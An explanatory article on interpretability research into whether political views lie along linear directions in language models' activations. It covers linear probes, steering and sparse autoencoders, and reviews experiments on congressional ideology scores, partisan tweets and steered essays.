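# Are political and moral views linearly represented inside language models?

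## What it means for a view to be a direction in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Some concepts, such as whether a film review is favourable, correspond to a direction in the space of those lists, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers rises as the concept becomes more present. This observation goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result near the list for "queen". The general form of the observation is called the linear representation hypothesis.

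Political and moral views are a harder case than film reviews because people disagree about what "left" or "fair" means, a text can report a view that its writer rejects, and one model can write in many voices. But if these views lie along directions, developers could measure a model's leaning without relying on its answers, and shift it without retraining.

### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

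Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the list of numbers for "bank" differs after "river" and after "savings". The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. Both compute a new list and add it to the old one, so a token's list at layer 20 is its starting list plus everything the layers up to that point have added. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

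The list of numbers for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Researchers often use the activation at the last token of a text, because attention heads only carry information forward from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Others use the shorter list that a single attention head computes before the model adds it to the residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so researchers can examine 1,024 heads.

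The choice of layer matters, but theory gives little help. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the existing proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer. Experiments, including those on political perspective, tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Nobody has fully explained this mismatch.

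### Reading, pushing and deleting

A list of numbers is a vector, and one can picture it as a point in space. A direction v is another list of the same length. To project an activation h onto v, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

s = h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … 

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, and let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. A text with activation (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. A text with activation (−1, 3, 0.5) scores −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. If v represents conservatism, the first text scores as more conservative. The activation's middle number doesn't affect the score because the middle number of v is 0.

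A linear probe is a set of weights of this kind that a researcher fits to labelled examples, often with a constant added. It is linear because it has no thresholds and does not multiply entries together.

Steering changes the activation along v while the model generates text. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, the first activation above becomes (3.2, −1, 2.1), and its score rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Ablation removes a direction or a part of the model to find out what the model loses. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it, which leaves h − (h·v)v. For the original activation, the result is (1.04, −1, −0.78), which scores zero. Researchers also ablate parts of the model, such as an attention head, by setting their output to zero or to an average value.

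Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the projection of one on the other after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Small cosines are common in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a near-zero cosine between, say, an "economic" and a "social" direction is poor evidence that training has separated the two. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened an earlier claim that unrelated concepts lie at right angles. High-dimensional spaces also have room for many nearly perpendicular directions, which lets a model represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that, under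 its assumptions, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if every concept must remain readable by a linear formula.

All of this assumes that someone has chosen a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds directions without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a very large set, each multiplied by a coefficient. A penalty keeps nearly all the coefficients at zero for any given token. Each learned direction and its coefficient make up an SAE feature. *Circuits Updates* (2024), working notes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mentions an SAE with 13 million features. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at texts where its coefficient is high. These names can be imprecise. When Anthropic's researchers collected texts about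 three named concepts and checked how the matching features responded, the labels did not describe the features perfectly. An SAE feature labeled "conservatism" therefore needs the same testing as a probe.

### Two recipes for a direction

Suppose a researcher has activations for several hundred conservative texts and several hundred liberal ones. The simplest direction is the mean difference: average each group and subtract,

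v = μ₁ − μ₂.

The alternative corrects this for the way the numbers vary together inside each group. If Σ is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair moves together, the corrected direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

This direction is called Fisher's linear discriminant. Ordinary regression on the two labels gives the same direction. Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting a probe, also gives it when the two groups are bell-shaped and have equal spread.

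An example with two numbers shows how different the recipes' directions can be. Suppose liberal texts average (0, 0) and conservative texts average (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so a text with an unusually high first number nearly always has an unusually high second number too. The second number, which might track how formal the writing is, has the same average in both groups and doesn't help tell them apart on its own.

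The mean difference is (1, 0), so it scores each text by the first number alone. The corrected direction is (5.26, −4.74), which points the same way as (1, −0.9), so it scores each text by the first number minus nine tenths of the second. A very formal liberal text at (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5 on the mean difference, above the average conservative text. On the corrected direction, it scores 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15, close to the liberal average of 0. Subtracting the second number cancels most of the noise in the first because the second number measures that noise.

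The standard measure of such a probe is the AUC (also AUROC), the chance that it scores a random conservative text higher than a random liberal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the AUC equals Φ(gap / (√2 × spread)), where the gap is the distance between the two group averages, the spread is the standard deviation within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

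| Direction | Gap | Spread | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), mean difference | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.45), half the correction | 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| (1, −0.9), full correction | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Every row is a single straight line through the space, and the concept in this example has no non-linear form. The mean difference got only 0.76 because it is a poor line for reading the concept. Someone who tried only that line, then trained a neural network and got 0.95, might wrongly conclude that the concept is non-linear.

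Real activations behave much like the toy example. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a range of directions between the two recipes, for truthfulness and sentiment, in three open models from different developers. On held-out examples, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best probes applied only part of the correction. With thousands of dimensions and too few examples, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so the researchers added a constant to its diagonal, which pulls the direction part of the way back towards the mean difference. The middle row of the table uses the same method.

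The correction relies on the noise keeping the same pattern. If the correlation flips from 0.9 to −0.9 in a new collection of texts, the direction (1, −0.9) adds noise where it used to cancel it, and its AUC falls to 0.65, while the mean difference stays at 0.76. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reserved the covariance correction for data of the same kind as the training set. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similar result for probes trained on textbook prose and tested on medical statements in other styles. On the hardest style, the plain mean difference beat logistic regression by 0.07 AUC on average. Political vocabulary and issues change from one election to the next, which is a reason to report both the corrected direction and the mean difference.

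Steering is another reason to distinguish between these methods of finding a direction. The mean difference moves an activation along the line on which the two groups differ. The corrected direction also moves it along the second number, on which the groups do not differ. When Sadeghi and Becker matched steering strengths by how much they disturbed unrelated text, the best truthfulness probe shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, so how much less effective a probe is for steering depends on the concept.

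Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two lists are different kinds of object, even though they have the same length. A mean difference is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. Their cosine in the toy example is 0.74. If the second number in each activation is recorded in units a tenth the size, its values become ten times larger. The displacement remains (1, 0), but the same probe becomes (1, −0.09) and the cosine rises to 0.996, although the texts and the model are the same. Using the cosine to compare a probe with a steering vector therefore assumes that the model's own scale is meaningful, which papers seldom state.

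### Four claims behind one phrase

Writers who call a political view "linearly represented" may be asserting any of these:

- a linear formula can decode the position from the activations;
- no non-linear formula decodes it better;
- the model uses the direction in producing its output;
- one direction is enough.

Decoding is the weakest claim and the easiest to establish. It means that, for a stated collection of texts, a weighted sum of the model's activations predicts the right label to within a stated error. Lee and colleagues stress that such a claim is true or false only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset, and that small changes to the concept can reverse the result. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged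 to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Linear probes could therefore read the board accurately, but only with labels that the researchers had not tried first. A poor result from a probe for "conservative" might likewise mean that the model sorts political text by a related concept.

Non-linear probes do better than linear ones in some experiments but not in others. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, use a working definition in which a feature is linearly represented if linear probes decode it accurately and non-linear probes do no better. Factual correctness did not meet this definition when Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes to tell whether a model's own answer to a trivia question was right. A small neural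 network reached an AUC of 0.76 against 0.71 for the covariance-corrected linear probe in Google's Gemma-2-2b, and 0.73 against 0.63 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The probes had hundreds of training examples for every dimension, so a poor estimate of Σ cannot explain the gap. In the medical study, a neural network gained only 0.037 on average, and the gain was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 conditions.

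But allowing any non-linear probe would spoil the comparison. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself from information that the model never combined. Linear probes are popular largely because they are too simple to do this.

Being able to decode a view from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. If the conservative politicians in a set of speeches mostly represent farming districts, a direction that tracks farm vocabulary would predict party very well, but the model might not use it for anything political. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and hold that only an intervention such as steering or ablation can provide evidence about use. Causal validity is the degree to which the model, in producing its output, uses a direction for the concept it is named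 after. High accuracy cannot establish causal validity, partly because quite different directions can classify equally well, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found on a medical task.

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circle to calculate which day comes a given number of days after another. If the days are evenly spaced, projecting them onto a line from the circle's center through Monday gives Tuesday the same score as Sunday, and Thursday the same score as Friday. Two directions together capture the whole circle. The finding led Chris Olah of Anthropic to separate two ideas that the usual definition had combined: that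 concepts are one-dimensional, and that they add and scale linearly. Olah considers the second property more fundamental, and a circular representation can have it.

Political views could fail the one-direction claim in a more ordinary way. A text's position on taxes and its position on immigration might each lie along a line, but not the same line. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) suspect this and, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, fit separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. If they are right, political views can still be decoded linearly, but a single left–right score can't capture them.

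### Whose view a reading describes

Suppose a user pastes in a conservative senator's speech and asks for a neutral summary. "Political orientation" can then refer to three things, each with a different value.

The text slant is the leaning of the text the model is reading, which here is conservative. The adopted perspective is the viewpoint a prompt asks the model to simulate, which here is that of an impartial reporter. If the user had asked for a progressive opponent's rebuttal to the same speech, the adopted perspective would be progressive. The default stance is the leaning of the model's own answers when nobody has requested a viewpoint. It has no visible effect on the summary. In the three chat models that Kim and colleagues examined, the default stance leaned liberal.

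Whether a direction tracks the slant of a text, a perspective the model has adopted, or the model's default stance depends first on the examples used to find it. Speeches sorted by party yield a direction for text slant, while prompts that request a statement by a named politician yield one for adopted perspective. Neither set of examples shows the model's default stance, so interpreting either direction as the model's own opinion requires further argument and another experiment. The token at which the activations are measured also matters. A neutral summary still contains clauses such as "the senator argues that taxes are too high", and a slant direction can score those words as conservative even though the summary doesn't endorse any position.

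Confusing the three would cause problems in monitoring. A developer who wants to know whether retraining has changed a model's values needs to track its default stance. An alarm based on the slant of the text would go off whenever a user pasted in a newspaper column, even if the default stance hadn't changed.

### Where the labels come from

The meaning of a probe's output depends on its labels, and two measures from outside computer science recur in this research. One is the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that asks people whether they agree or disagree with 62 propositions and places them on a plane with two axes. The horizontal axis is economic and runs from left, for collective or state control of the economy, to right, for free markets. The vertical axis is social and runs from libertarian to authoritarian. The compass has a separate social axis because economic and social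 positions don't always align. Hu and colleagues repeat the website's example of France's National Front, which is commonly described as far right but has economic policies that lean left.

DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the 1980s, scores members of the United States Congress from their votes alone. The input is a table with a row for each lawmaker and a column for each roll call, a vote in which Congress records every member's choice by name. The statistical model gives each lawmaker a position in a space with few dimensions, and gives each roll call two points, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one if it fails. In the model, a lawmaker will probably vote for the nearer outcome. A computer adjusts all the positions together to make the votes actually cast as probable as possible. Lawmakers who usually vote alike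 end up closer together than those who seldom agree.

The first dimension runs from −1, most liberal, to 1, most conservative. Political scientists chose those words after seeing which lawmakers fell at each end, and no one codes the bills themselves as liberal or conservative. The scores therefore describe voting behaviour in one country's legislature, and they follow party very closely. In recent Congresses nearly every Democrat has scored to the left of nearly every Republican, so a probe that had picked up only party membership would already rank lawmakers fairly well.

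## Reading political position from activations

Kim and colleagues looked for DW-NOMINATE scores inside three chat models. They used the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) because its term ended before the September 2022 training data cutoff for Meta's Llama-2 models. With replacements, non-voting delegates and the President, that came to 552 people.

The researchers used one prompt for each lawmaker. The user's message asks for a statement by the named lawmaker, "a politician in the United States". The researchers also wrote the start of the reply, "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations at that point, before the model generated any text. Only the name differs between prompts, and the rest of the text has no political content.

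The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct from the French company Mistral AI, and Vicuna-7b, a version of Llama-2 with extra training on conversations. Each has 1,024 attention heads, and each head outputs a list of 128 numbers. For every head, the researchers fitted a separate probe that predicts a lawmaker's score y as a weighted sum θ·x of the head's output x. Their method, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise

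Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which stops the 128 weights from fitting the quirks of a few hundred people. The researchers tried seven values of λ and chose 1, but the choice mattered little. The best Llama-2 head reached 0.854 with λ = 1 and 0.818 with no penalty.

These figures are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers split the lawmakers at random into two halves of 276, fitted the probe on one half, and used it to rank the other half, so that it was tested only on lawmakers it had not been fitted to. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two results.

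| Model | Best head, linear probe | Best head, non-linear probe | Average of 32 best heads | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

The information is widespread. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 scored around 0.8, and averaging the predictions of the best 512 heads in Llama-2, half of its total, still gave 0.848. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, replicated the result, getting the same 0.854 for Llama-2, 0.881 for the newer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.833 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Scores were similar for three earlier Congresses, from 1999 to 2005.

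The non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, did slightly better than the linear probes in two models and slightly worse in the third. By Kim and colleagues' working definition, this near-tie means that political perspective is linearly represented. The evidence is modest because 276 training examples are very few for a neural network to learn a non-linear relationship from. Also, if the labels mostly reflect the gap between two parties, a linear probe can already detect it.

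### How much of the correlation is party

DW-NOMINATE scores follow party so closely that predictions could correlate highly with them overall and still rank legislators poorly within each party.

Suppose the two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap. Both assumptions are close to the truth for the 116th Congress. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. Democrats then fill the lower half and Republicans the upper half, so the party averages are 1/4 and 3/4. Each lawmaker's rank is the party average plus a deviation from it. The party averages have a variance of 1/16. The deviations, spread evenly over a width of 1/2, have a variance of 1/48. Together these make 1/12, the variance of all the ranks. If the probe also separates the parties completely, its ranks divide in the same way, and the overall correlation is

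ρ = (1/16 + r/48) / (1/12) = 0.75 + 0.25r,

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ranks within a party. For Llama-2's best head, 0.854 gives an r of about 0.42. The best Mistral head comes out at 0.38 and the best Vicuna head at 0.44, while the 32-head averages range from 0.46 to 0.54.

With an r of 0.42, the probe would put two randomly chosen Democrats in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a probe that misplaces a few lawmakers across the party line must order lawmakers within each party more accurately to compensate. If it ranked a random Republican to the right of a random Democrat 95% of the time, r within the parties would have to be about 0.57.

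A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered their members at random would reach only 0.75, so the heads do carry more information than party alone. But under the same assumptions, a list of party labels would score √0.75, or 0.866, which is higher than the best single head in all three models. Spearman's method gives tied entries their average rank, so the list isn't penalized for wrong order within a party, as the probe is.

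The paper's control experiments don't remove the doubt, though they show that the probes' flexibility and lucky selection explain very little of the 0.85 correlation. Kim and colleagues refitted their probes to altered labels to check whether the probes could fit anything. When the scores were shuffled among lawmakers, the correlation dropped to about 0.15. It probably stayed above zero because it comes from the best of 1,024 heads, which would reach around 0.14 by chance alone.

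They also cubed the scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing, and replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls about three times as y goes from −1 to 1. Cubing barely changed Llama-2's Spearman correlation (0.842), but R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, fell from 0.821 to 0.613. The sine labels gave a correlation of 0.551 and an R² of 0.298.

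A representation that is linear in the original score would produce this pattern. So would a representation of party. Suppose Democrats average −0.45 and Republicans 0.45, with a bell-shaped spread of 0.12 or 0.15 around each average, which is roughly how recent Congresses look. One can then work out the R² that a party label would achieve on each set of labels:

| Labels | Best Llama-2 head | Party label, spread 0.15 | Party label, spread 0.12 |
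|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.821 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cubed | 0.613 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| sin(10y) | 0.298 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Shuffled | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |

Cubing stretches the differences among members of the same party, so party accounts for less of the variation. The sine wave happens to be high for most Democrats and low for most Republicans, so even this strange label is partly predictable.

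Separate correlations for Democrats and Republicans would settle the matter, but neither the paper nor its appendices report them. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) ran a different kind of experiment in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. They gave ChatGPT pairs of senators from the same Congress, asked which was more conservative (or more liberal), and turned the 5,151 comparisons into a scale. The scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Senators are better known than most House members, the prompts stated each senator's party, and ChatGPT was a stronger model than the three 7B ones. Even so, its answers held considerable detail about positions within each party, and a probe for ideology ought to find some of it.

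The labels themselves partly explain a low r. Voteview, which publishes the scores, describes votes in the 116th House in which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats broke with their party and voted with nearly every Republican. DW-NOMINATE treats those as conservative votes and moves the four towards the centre. If a model's activations placed Ocasio-Cortez on the far left of the party, where most observers would place her, the evaluation would count that as an error.

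### Memorised names and scores

The prompts contain a name and almost nothing else, so the probes can only be detecting what the model has stored about the person. Kim and colleagues caution that a model might simply have memorised the scores, which are public and probably appear in the training data.

Testing a probe on held-out lawmakers shows that the probe didn't memorise their names, but the model itself may have memorised their political scores. A probe trained on half of Congress could learn where the model stores those scores and then read them for the other half.

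Language models seem unlikely to be recalling the scores literally, at least judging by ChatGPT, whose answers followed public reputation where it differs from voting records. The scale that Wu and colleagues built from those answers ranks Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative senator and Chuck Grassley as the 8th, while DW-NOMINATE ranks them 38th and 48th. The scale ranks Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator, as did surveyed political activists, while DW-NOMINATE ranks Elizabeth Warren as the most liberal.

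A harder objection is that a model could attach "Republican" or "staunch conservative" to a name the way it attaches a birthplace, without any broader concept of conservatism. To test how much the name contributes, Nourji replaced the request for a statement with the unrelated task of spelling the person's name backwards. New probes fitted to those activations still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores, with best-head correlations of 0.771 in Llama-2, 0.682 in Llama-3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen2.5. These values are close to the 0.75 that a probe would reach by separating the parties and ordering the members of each at random. One reading is that the name alone is enough to activate information about the person's party, and that preparing to speak for the person adds finer detail. The experiment can't confirm this because it, too, lacks separate figures for each party.

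The news-outlet test addresses the worry about stored scores in another way. Kim and colleagues took 400 popular American outlets that the rating company Ad Fontes Media had placed on a left-right scale. Each rating combines the judgments of panels with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. Kim and colleagues prompted for a statement from a news source and started the reply with the outlet's name and "reported that". They applied the 32 best lawmaker probes without refitting them and got correlations with these ratings of 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720.

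Fox News has no DW-NOMINATE score for a model to memorise, so the probes must have found something that lawmakers and outlets share. Outlets also don't belong to parties, so a gap between two camps is less likely to inflate the correlation. This makes the result better evidence for a general left–right direction than the higher figures for lawmakers. But it can't rule out that the probes track reputation. People describe outlets as conservative or liberal as readily as they do politicians, so a single direction for "described as conservative" would also pass the test.

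Results from pictures have a similar limit. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied a probe built from lawmakers' names to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL. Its average output on 550 official congressional portraits correlated with the lawmakers' scores at 0.54. For 1,367 images that members posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. Zhang accepts that the model may recognise some faces, in which case a portrait identifies the lawmaker much as a name would.

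Kim and colleagues also had the models write essays on issues such as immigration and abortion, with no politician in the prompt, and ran the probes on every token. In the Mistral essays they print, a passage on the benefits of immigration gets liberal scores, and one that calls abortion the ending of a human life gets conservative scores. A probe that had only learned to match names to scores should have produced noise. But the evidence consists of examples, and nobody measured how often the token scores agreed with human judgment.

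The essays also show why the absolute value of a reading calls for caution. Over 90 essays per model, the average token score was 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna, all slightly on the conservative side. Yet an AI rater judged that the same models leaned liberal by default, based on short statements of belief they wrote on the same issues. The two sets of texts came from different prompts, so they could differ in slant. A simpler possibility is that moving from name prompts to essays shifts all of the probe's outputs by a fixed amount, so that zero no longer marks the political centre. Such a shift would not affect comparisons between passages in the same essay, but it could push a model's average above zero even if the model isn't conservative.

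### Party from the text of a tweet

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used text instead of names. The data are 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each one, and fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict the party.

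| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 and later | 0.92–0.945 |

The probe does little better than guessing in the earliest layers. By layer 14 party is easy to decode, and it stays so up to the output. Tam concentrated on layer 18, where the direction is stable and enough layers remain for an intervention to take effect. The probe's AUC there is 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. The second figure is safer because it counts only tweets that the probe wasn't fitted to. Using the difference between the parties' mean activations instead gives an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes this as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but correlated noise can produce the same gap even when there is only one.

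Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features give some idea of what the direction responds to. Tam trained an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at once, and found that a probe on those features reached an AUC of 0.911. Of the ten features with the largest weights, five respond to recognisable political content. One responds to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top 30 tweets all come from Republicans. Another feature's top 30 tweets all come from Democrats. Tam describes that feature as voting rights and democracy framing, but *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up on the same model, calls it progressive legislative advocacy, so these names are loose. The follow-up also describes the Republican feature as anti-Biden rhetoric. A direction that relies on such a feature partly measures who was president when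 the tweets were written, and it might do worse on tweets from another period.

The probe may also be recognising individual authors. The dataset has hundreds of tweets for a typical member, and members have habits. Indiana's senators write about Hoosiers, for example, and Rand Paul wishes everyone a happy Festivus each December. If one person's tweets appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to associate that person's style with their party and use it to classify the held-out tweets correctly. Tam reports five-fold cross-validation but doesn't say whether each author's tweets were kept in the same fold. Keeping them together, like holding out lawmakers in the name experiment, would show how much of the 0.935 comes from partisanship in general.

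### An AUC of 0.945 against an accuracy of 64.4%

Tam also asked Llama 3.1 directly for the party behind a single tweet, without naming the author, and it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. This accuracy is on a different scale from the AUC for the activations, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much more the activations contain than the model can report. Accuracy is the share of tweets labeled correctly, while AUC compares pairs of tweets without requiring a label for either one.

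Tam's explanation is that many tweets carry no partisan signal, which lowers accuracy more than AUC. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose 30% of each party's tweets are about topics like Halloween, and the probe gives them all the same middle score but gets every other tweet right. Accuracy is then 70% plus half of the remaining 30%, or 85%. AUC compares pairs of tweets, one from each party, and falls only when both are uninformative. That happens in 9% of pairs, half of which are ordered correctly by chance, so the AUC is 0.955.

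But uninformative tweets can't explain a score as low as 64.4%. A perfect judge would score that low only if 71% of the tweets were uninformative, and then no probe could get an AUC much above 0.75. The averages and spreads in Tam's follow-up allow a fairer comparison. Democratic tweets score −0.086 on average (standard deviation 0.073), and Republican tweets score 0.080 (standard deviation 0.097). If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the parties are equally common, the best cut-off would label about 84% of tweets correctly.

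That leaves a gap of about 20 percentage points on the same scale. Tam infers that the model encodes far more partisan signal than its answers show. But some of the gap comes from the probe's training on well over a hundred thousand labelled tweets, which let it learn how these particular politicians write, while the model got a question and no examples. The model may also have favoured one party in its answers, which lowers accuracy even when the underlying ranking is good. Two further tests would help separate these causes. The first is to measure the AUC of the model's own output, using the probability it gives to "Republican" over "Democrat". The second is to refit the probe on a few dozen tweets to see how fast its advantage disappears.

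### Two probes, two meanings of political position

The tweet probe measures text slant, because the model has just read a partisan text without being asked to speak for anyone. In Kim and colleagues' setup, the model has read no political text and is about to speak for a named lawmaker, so their probes measure adopted perspective, mixed with whatever the model associates with the name alone.

The essay experiment hints that the representations of adopted perspective and text slant overlap, since probes fitted to names gave sensible scores to political sentences. But the model was writing those sentences itself, voicing each side of a debate in turn, so perspective and slant changed together. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct now has a probe of each kind, Nourji's for lawmakers and Tam's for tweets. Neither study applied its probe to the other's prompts, so it is still unknown whether the two probes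 find the same direction.

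## Steering political output along a direction

A probe can detect a political position in a model's activations even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers push the activations along the probe's direction while the model writes, then check whether the politics of the text change. They often do, but a direction that makes a statement on immigration conservative can leave a simulated vote unchanged or shift it in the opposite direction.

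### Where the push goes and how strong it is

Kim and colleagues intervened on individual attention heads. They replaced a head's output x with

x′ = x + ασθ,

where θ is the list of weights in that head's probe, σ estimates the standard deviation of the head's activations, and the researcher chooses α. A positive α pushes towards the conservative end and a negative α towards the liberal end. The factor σ gives a larger push to heads whose activations naturally vary more.

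The push changes the head's own probe reading from θ·x to θ·x + ασ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If σ is 0.5, the squared weights add up to 0.04 and α is 20, the reading rises by 0.4, which is nearly the distance from the average Democrat to the political centre. If the weights were twice as large, the same α would raise it by 1.6. The published formula doesn't scale θ to length 1, so an α of 20 can produce quite different pushes in two heads or two models.

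Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, scaled their directions to length 1 and measured the standard deviation, σ, along them. Their α of 25 therefore moves each chosen head's output 25 standard deviations along its direction, far beyond anything ordinary text is likely to produce.

Kim and colleagues simultaneously steered the K attention heads with the most accurate probes, at every token the model generated. The effect can build up as the text grows, because the altered activations feed into later layers and later tokens. Each new word also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a conservative first sentence makes a conservative second sentence more likely even without further steering.

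Tam instead changed the residual stream at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 15 to 30% of the activation's length. An activation's component along a random direction is typically 1.6% of its length, so even the smallest change was about ten times that size.

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. Kim and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether steered essays were coherent and comprehensive. When the steering strength, α, was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of each of the three models' essays met that standard. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion turned into an endless repetition of "or are not able to work". The researchers kept α between −30 and 30 for their main experiment, but when Zhang used the same method to simulate votes, a strength of 30 often produced unreadable answers.

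### Statements on nine issues

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked for a statement on an issue and started the reply with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". They generated 1,134 essays, one for each combination of three models, nine issues, six values of K from 16 to 96 and seven values of α. The prompts didn't request a viewpoint, so the experiment tested whether steering could move the default stance. The probes, however, came from prompts that asked the model to speak for a lawmaker.

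GPT-4o rated every essay on a seven-point scale. The researchers report higher scores as more conservative, but their printed instructions define 7 as "strongly liberal", so they presumably reversed the ratings. The sample essays move in the intended direction.

| Model | Correlation between α and slant | Share of variation (correlation squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.607 | 37% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.396 | 16% |
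| Vicuna-7b | 0.381 | 15% |

These figures cover only the 189 essays per model from runs that pushed 64, 80 or 96 heads. Pushing fewer heads had less effect. In Llama-2, 32 heads were best for predicting a lawmaker's position, but not for steering.

Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science, although the correlation was positive for all nine issues. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. Steering also changed the length of the essays. On gun control and climate change, liberal steering produced much longer essays than conservative steering.

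The printed essays show that an average rating can hide contradictions within an essay. At α = 20, Llama-2's statement on immigration called for controlled, merit-based entry and rejected "socialism or globalism", a clear shift from the unsteered version's support for a pathway to citizenship. On same-sex marriage, steering at the same strength added a conservative position without removing the liberal one. The essay first said everyone should be able to marry a person of their choice, regardless of gender, and then defined marriage as between a man and a woman.

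Kim and colleagues recruited three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans to check GPT-4o's ratings. The agreement between GPT-4o and their average rating was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Because this was measured on only 21 essays, all from Llama-2, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.96. Essays from a steering experiment may also be easier to rate than ordinary political text, because many of them are strongly partisan. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.626 between the average of three model judges and three human raters on 100 responses, which were deliberately taken from the experimental condition on which the model judges agreed least. The reliability of GPT-4o's ratings for Mistral and Vicuna essays is unknown, and noisy ratings would make steering look weaker than it is.

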